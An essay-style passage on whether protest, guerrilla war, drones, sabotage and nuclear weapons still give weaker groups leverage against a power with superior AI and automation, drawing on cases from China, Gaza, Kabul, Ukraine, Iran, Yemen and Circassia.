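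It is harder to tell whether the systems worked, because police buy them where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues dealt with this by using the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest but which police do not control. Weather that usually encouraged unrest had less effect in places where the police had already acquired more facial recognition. AI bought by other government departments made no such difference, so the result is probably not just due to those places being richer or better run. After buying more facial recognition, police forces hired fewer officers and moved toward skilled desk jobs.

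Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. They count unrest using a database of news reports, so if the police with the best cameras were also better at keeping protests out of the news, the study would overstate how much unrest the cameras prevented.

The results are still bad news for nonviolent movements, which depend on large numbers of people showing their faces in public, but armed groups can hide. In October 2023 Hamas took 251 hostages into Gaza, which is only about 365 square kilometers and was among the most closely watched places in the world. In two years of war, Israeli forces rescued eight of them alive, while most of the others who survived came home through negotiated releases. The number of rescues was low partly because Israel feared that guards would kill hostages during a rescue, even where it knew their location. But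 Hamas could clearly still hide people in Gaza despite Israel's aircraft, intercepted calls and AI.

A military can also watch people closely and still misunderstand what they are doing. In August 2021 American drones followed a white Toyota around Kabul for about eight hours before one of them destroyed it. The military believed the driver worked for the Islamic State and was carrying explosives. He worked for an American aid organization and had been loading containers of water. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. A neighbor could have quickly corrected the mistake, but the people deciding whether to strike had no way to ask one. Better AI might have noticed that the car had stopped at the aid organization's office, but it might also have found more suspicious-looking cars than people had time to check.

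Such errors harm the stronger side only if it cares about them. They can create new enemies, embarrass its allies and upset its voters. A power indifferent to civilian deaths would not need such accurate information, which was part of Liberman's point about ruthlessness.

### Cheap drones in Ukraine and the Persian Gulf

The war in Ukraine has shown how much damage a weaker country can do with cheap weapons. Ukraine had almost no navy when Russia invaded in 2022, but that April it sank the flagship of Russia's Black Sea Fleet with missiles. It then used drone boats packed with explosives to force most of the fleet from Crimea to ports farther east. In June 2025 Ukrainian agents hid 117 small drones in trucks, drove them deep into Russia and attacked several air bases. Ukraine said it hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that it hit about 20 and destroyed around ten. The drones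 cost at most a few thousand dollars each, and the aircraft they destroyed included bombers that Russia no longer makes.

Ukraine also had help that a country facing an AI-dominant power might not get. Its allies supplied money, weapons and satellite intelligence, and many of its drones used Chinese parts. Even after extremely heavy losses, Russia did not give back the land it had taken, and it still held about a fifth of the country at the end of 2025.

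Iran had a much weaker air force than its attackers in the 2026 war, but it damaged American companies' data centers and closed the Strait of Hormuz. About a fifth of the world's oil had passed through the strait before the war. An Iranian Shahed drone costs between $20,000 and $50,000, while a Patriot interceptor costs roughly $4 million. A defender that used one Patriot for each drone would spend around a hundred times as much as the attacker. Armies avoid this where they can by shooting drones down with guns, jamming them or sending cheaper drones against them.

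Automation would make interceptors cheaper, so their cost relative to attack drones could improve a great deal for a dominant power. It would make the drones cheaper too, but a country under bombardment might have trouble keeping its factories open or importing parts.

Another drawback of threatening to close a strait is that the closure might do most harm to people who had no control over the war. Asian countries that buy oil and gas from the Gulf suffered most. Americans also paid more, because oil trades on a world market, but a self-sufficient power could protect itself from much of this.

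Armed groups have sometimes won a deal by threatening shipping. The Houthis, an armed movement that governs much of Yemen, began attacking merchant ships in November 2023, and traffic through the Suez Canal fell by more than half. The United States bombed them for about seven weeks in the spring of 2025, at a cost of more than $1 billion. It stopped in May after the Houthis agreed to leave American ships alone, though they kept attacking Israel. The Houthis could make this deal because their leaders controlled the people who fired the missiles.

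### Sabotage, armed resistance and nuclear weapons

As the Houthis' deal suggests, who controls a threat matters almost as much as how much harm it could do:

| Type of threat | Who can use it | Who can promise to stop | How automation could weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | Individuals and small groups | Often nobody | Cheap guards and quick repairs |
| Armed resistance | Groups with recruits, weapons and places to hide | A commander, if the fighters are united | Better detection and no soldiers to kill |
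| Nuclear attack | Nine governments | The government | Better tracking of launchers and better missile defense |

Sabotage takes few people, because someone who knows a power grid or a mine can disable it with modest equipment. An automated economy would also have many transformers, cables and data centers to protect. But sabotaging a mine from inside usually requires working there, and a fully automated mine would have no workers. Opponents could still attack computer networks remotely, although a power with much better AI would probably find and repair weaknesses faster than they could exploit them.

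Armed resistance can deny a power the use of territory for years, but it needs a steady supply of recruits and usually foreign weapons. Most armed campaigns fail even now. They put pressure on a stronger side partly by killing its soldiers, which turns its voters against the war. An occupier that used robots would avoid most of those deaths. The guerrillas would then have to make the occupation too expensive, and a power with an enormous automated economy could bear financial losses more easily than deaths.

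Nuclear weapons are the strongest protection for a weaker state because they would let it destroy a city even in a war it was certain to lose. Ukraine gave up about 1,900 Soviet warheads in the 1990s in return for assurances that Russia, Britain and the United States would respect its borders. Ukraine never had the codes to use them, so it might not have been able to make them a working deterrent. North Korea built its own nuclear weapons and has not been invaded, though its artillery within range of Seoul had already deterred an attack for decades before that.

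AI might make even this threat less reliable by helping to track submarines and mobile launchers or shoot down more missiles. Suppose a country fires 100 warheads and a dominant power has an independent 99 percent chance of stopping each one. The chance that at least one gets through is still about 63 percent. At 99.9 percent, that chance falls to about 10 percent. Leaders might be tempted by those odds, but they could never fully test such a defense before a real attack, and one hidden flaw could let many warheads through.

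A nuclear threat is also believable only for the gravest matters, because a government that would be destroyed in return will not plausibly fire a missile over a tariff, an unfair mining contract or the mistreatment of its workers abroad. Nuclear weapons can therefore protect a country from conquest without getting it good terms on much else. They also give its people no leverage over their own rulers, as in North Korea. Most governments do not have nuclear weapons, and a dominant power would have a strong motive to stop any of them from trying to get them.

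### When people can only do harm

A population is in danger when it has nothing to offer a government except an end to the harm its resistance causes. "Draining the Sea" (2004), a study by Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Dylan Balch-Lindsay of wars between 1945 and 2000, found that governments were more likely to commit mass killings when they were fighting guerrillas, especially guerrillas who had strong civilian support or posed a major military threat. So the unity and strength that make resistance effective can also lead a government to attack the whole population.

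The Circassians, who lived on the northeastern coast of the Black Sea, fought Russian expansion for decades. Russia wanted to secure the coast and settle loyal people there, and it had little use for the Circassians as workers. After defeating them in 1864, Russia's army drove most of the survivors out to the Ottoman Empire, and very large numbers died of hunger and disease on the way. Russia did not try to rule them through their leaders. By contrast, the British kept recruiting Indian soldiers after the rebellion of 1857 because they could not run India without them.

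An example with invented numbers shows how usefulness can protect people who resist. Suppose a population can do 30 of damage a year to an occupier, while its work is worth 50 a year to the occupier. Expelling the population would cost the equivalent of 20 a year plus the 50 in lost work, or 70 in total, so the occupier would do better to concede up to 30 in return for peace. If machines take over the work, expulsion costs only 20, so the population can win at most 20. If the population could do 60 of damage, that limit would stay the same, and the occupier would only have a stronger reason to expel it.

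If robots also made expulsion easier, the limit would fall further. It might stay higher if other governments threatened to retaliate or the power's own voters refused to accept expulsion. But those voters could lose sympathy for people who kept up constant attacks.

Outsiders who can rely only on threats would probably do best to carry them out only if the power attacked or broke an agreement. That would give the power something to lose by acting against them. The outsiders would also need leaders who could hold their forces back and whom the power could not quickly kill or capture. American forces, for example, captured Maduro in a few hours.
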